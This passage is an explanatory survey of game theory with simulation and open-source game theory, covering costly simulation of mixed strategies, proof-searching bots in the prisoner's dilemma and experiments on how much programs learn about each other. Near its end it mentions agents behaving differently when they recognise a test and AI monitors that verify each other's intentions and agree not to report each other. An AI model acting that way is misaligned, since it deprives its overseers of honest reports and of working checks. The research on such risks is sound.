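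Simulation may stop helping if the program makes random choices that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* considers an agent that can learn an opponent's mixed strategy, meaning the probability of each action, but not which action it will take. Suppose that Alice gains 20 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses 100 if it defects, and that simulating the robot costs her 2. If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth

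20q - 100(1 - q) = 120q - 100

This is positive as long as q is above 83.3%. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot above that level, so Bob has no reason to send a more cooperative one. But she needs q to be at least 85% to recover the 2 she spent. She foresees that she would lose money by simulating, so she doesn't. Bob then has no reason to cooperate and Alice walks away, so knowing the exact probabilities doesn't help her in this game.

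The result changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially, for a gain of 10 if it cooperates and a loss of 25 if it defects. She does better with partial trust if q falls below about 88%. Bob earns more when she trusts him fully, so he keeps q at about that level, where full trust is worth almost 6 to her, enough to cover the cost of the simulation. Both can profit if Bob only occasionally sends a robot that always defects. Learning only the probabilities can also help where privacy matters. In the password example, the potential thief would learn that the partner picks letters at random, but not which letters.

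### Reading the opponent's program

An agent that can read its opponent's program may not need to run it. In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies such programs in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1.

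One of the programs, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can never lose to a defector, because the system it uses cannot prove a false statement. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot both find a proof and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first.

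Duclaux and colleagues then replace the opponent's code with a belief about it, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be using. A cautious version of DupocBot cooperates if the programs that would provably cooperate with it have a combined probability above some threshold. For example, it cooperates if the threshold is 70% and the combined probability is 80%. But if a program that always defects can produce the same belief, this version of DupocBot loses 1 and the defector earns 3.

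They prove that partial information of this kind is useless if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes. The only stable outcomes without randomisation are then those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. For example, learning which company built an agent does not help if the company can supply an honest and a dishonest version under the same name. Testing has a similar limit, since a program can behave well on every tested input and differently on any other. An agent may also act differently if it recognises a test, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*.

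Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with eight programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. More information generally raised the highest level of cooperation possible in equilibrium, except in a few narrow ranges where the programs knew very little. It had the same effect in simulated populations where higher-earning programs became more common. When programs had full access to their opponents' code, every simulated population ended up cooperating completely, or about 96% of them under a different assumption about which proofs the programs can find in time. The programs are only a few lines long, so the results do not show that anyone could prove similar things about a large neural network.

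Agents that can verify each other's intentions may also be better able to cooperate against a third party. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems whose job is to monitor one another. If two such systems can each confirm that the other will stay silent, they may agree not to report each other, so the people who deploy them may want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.
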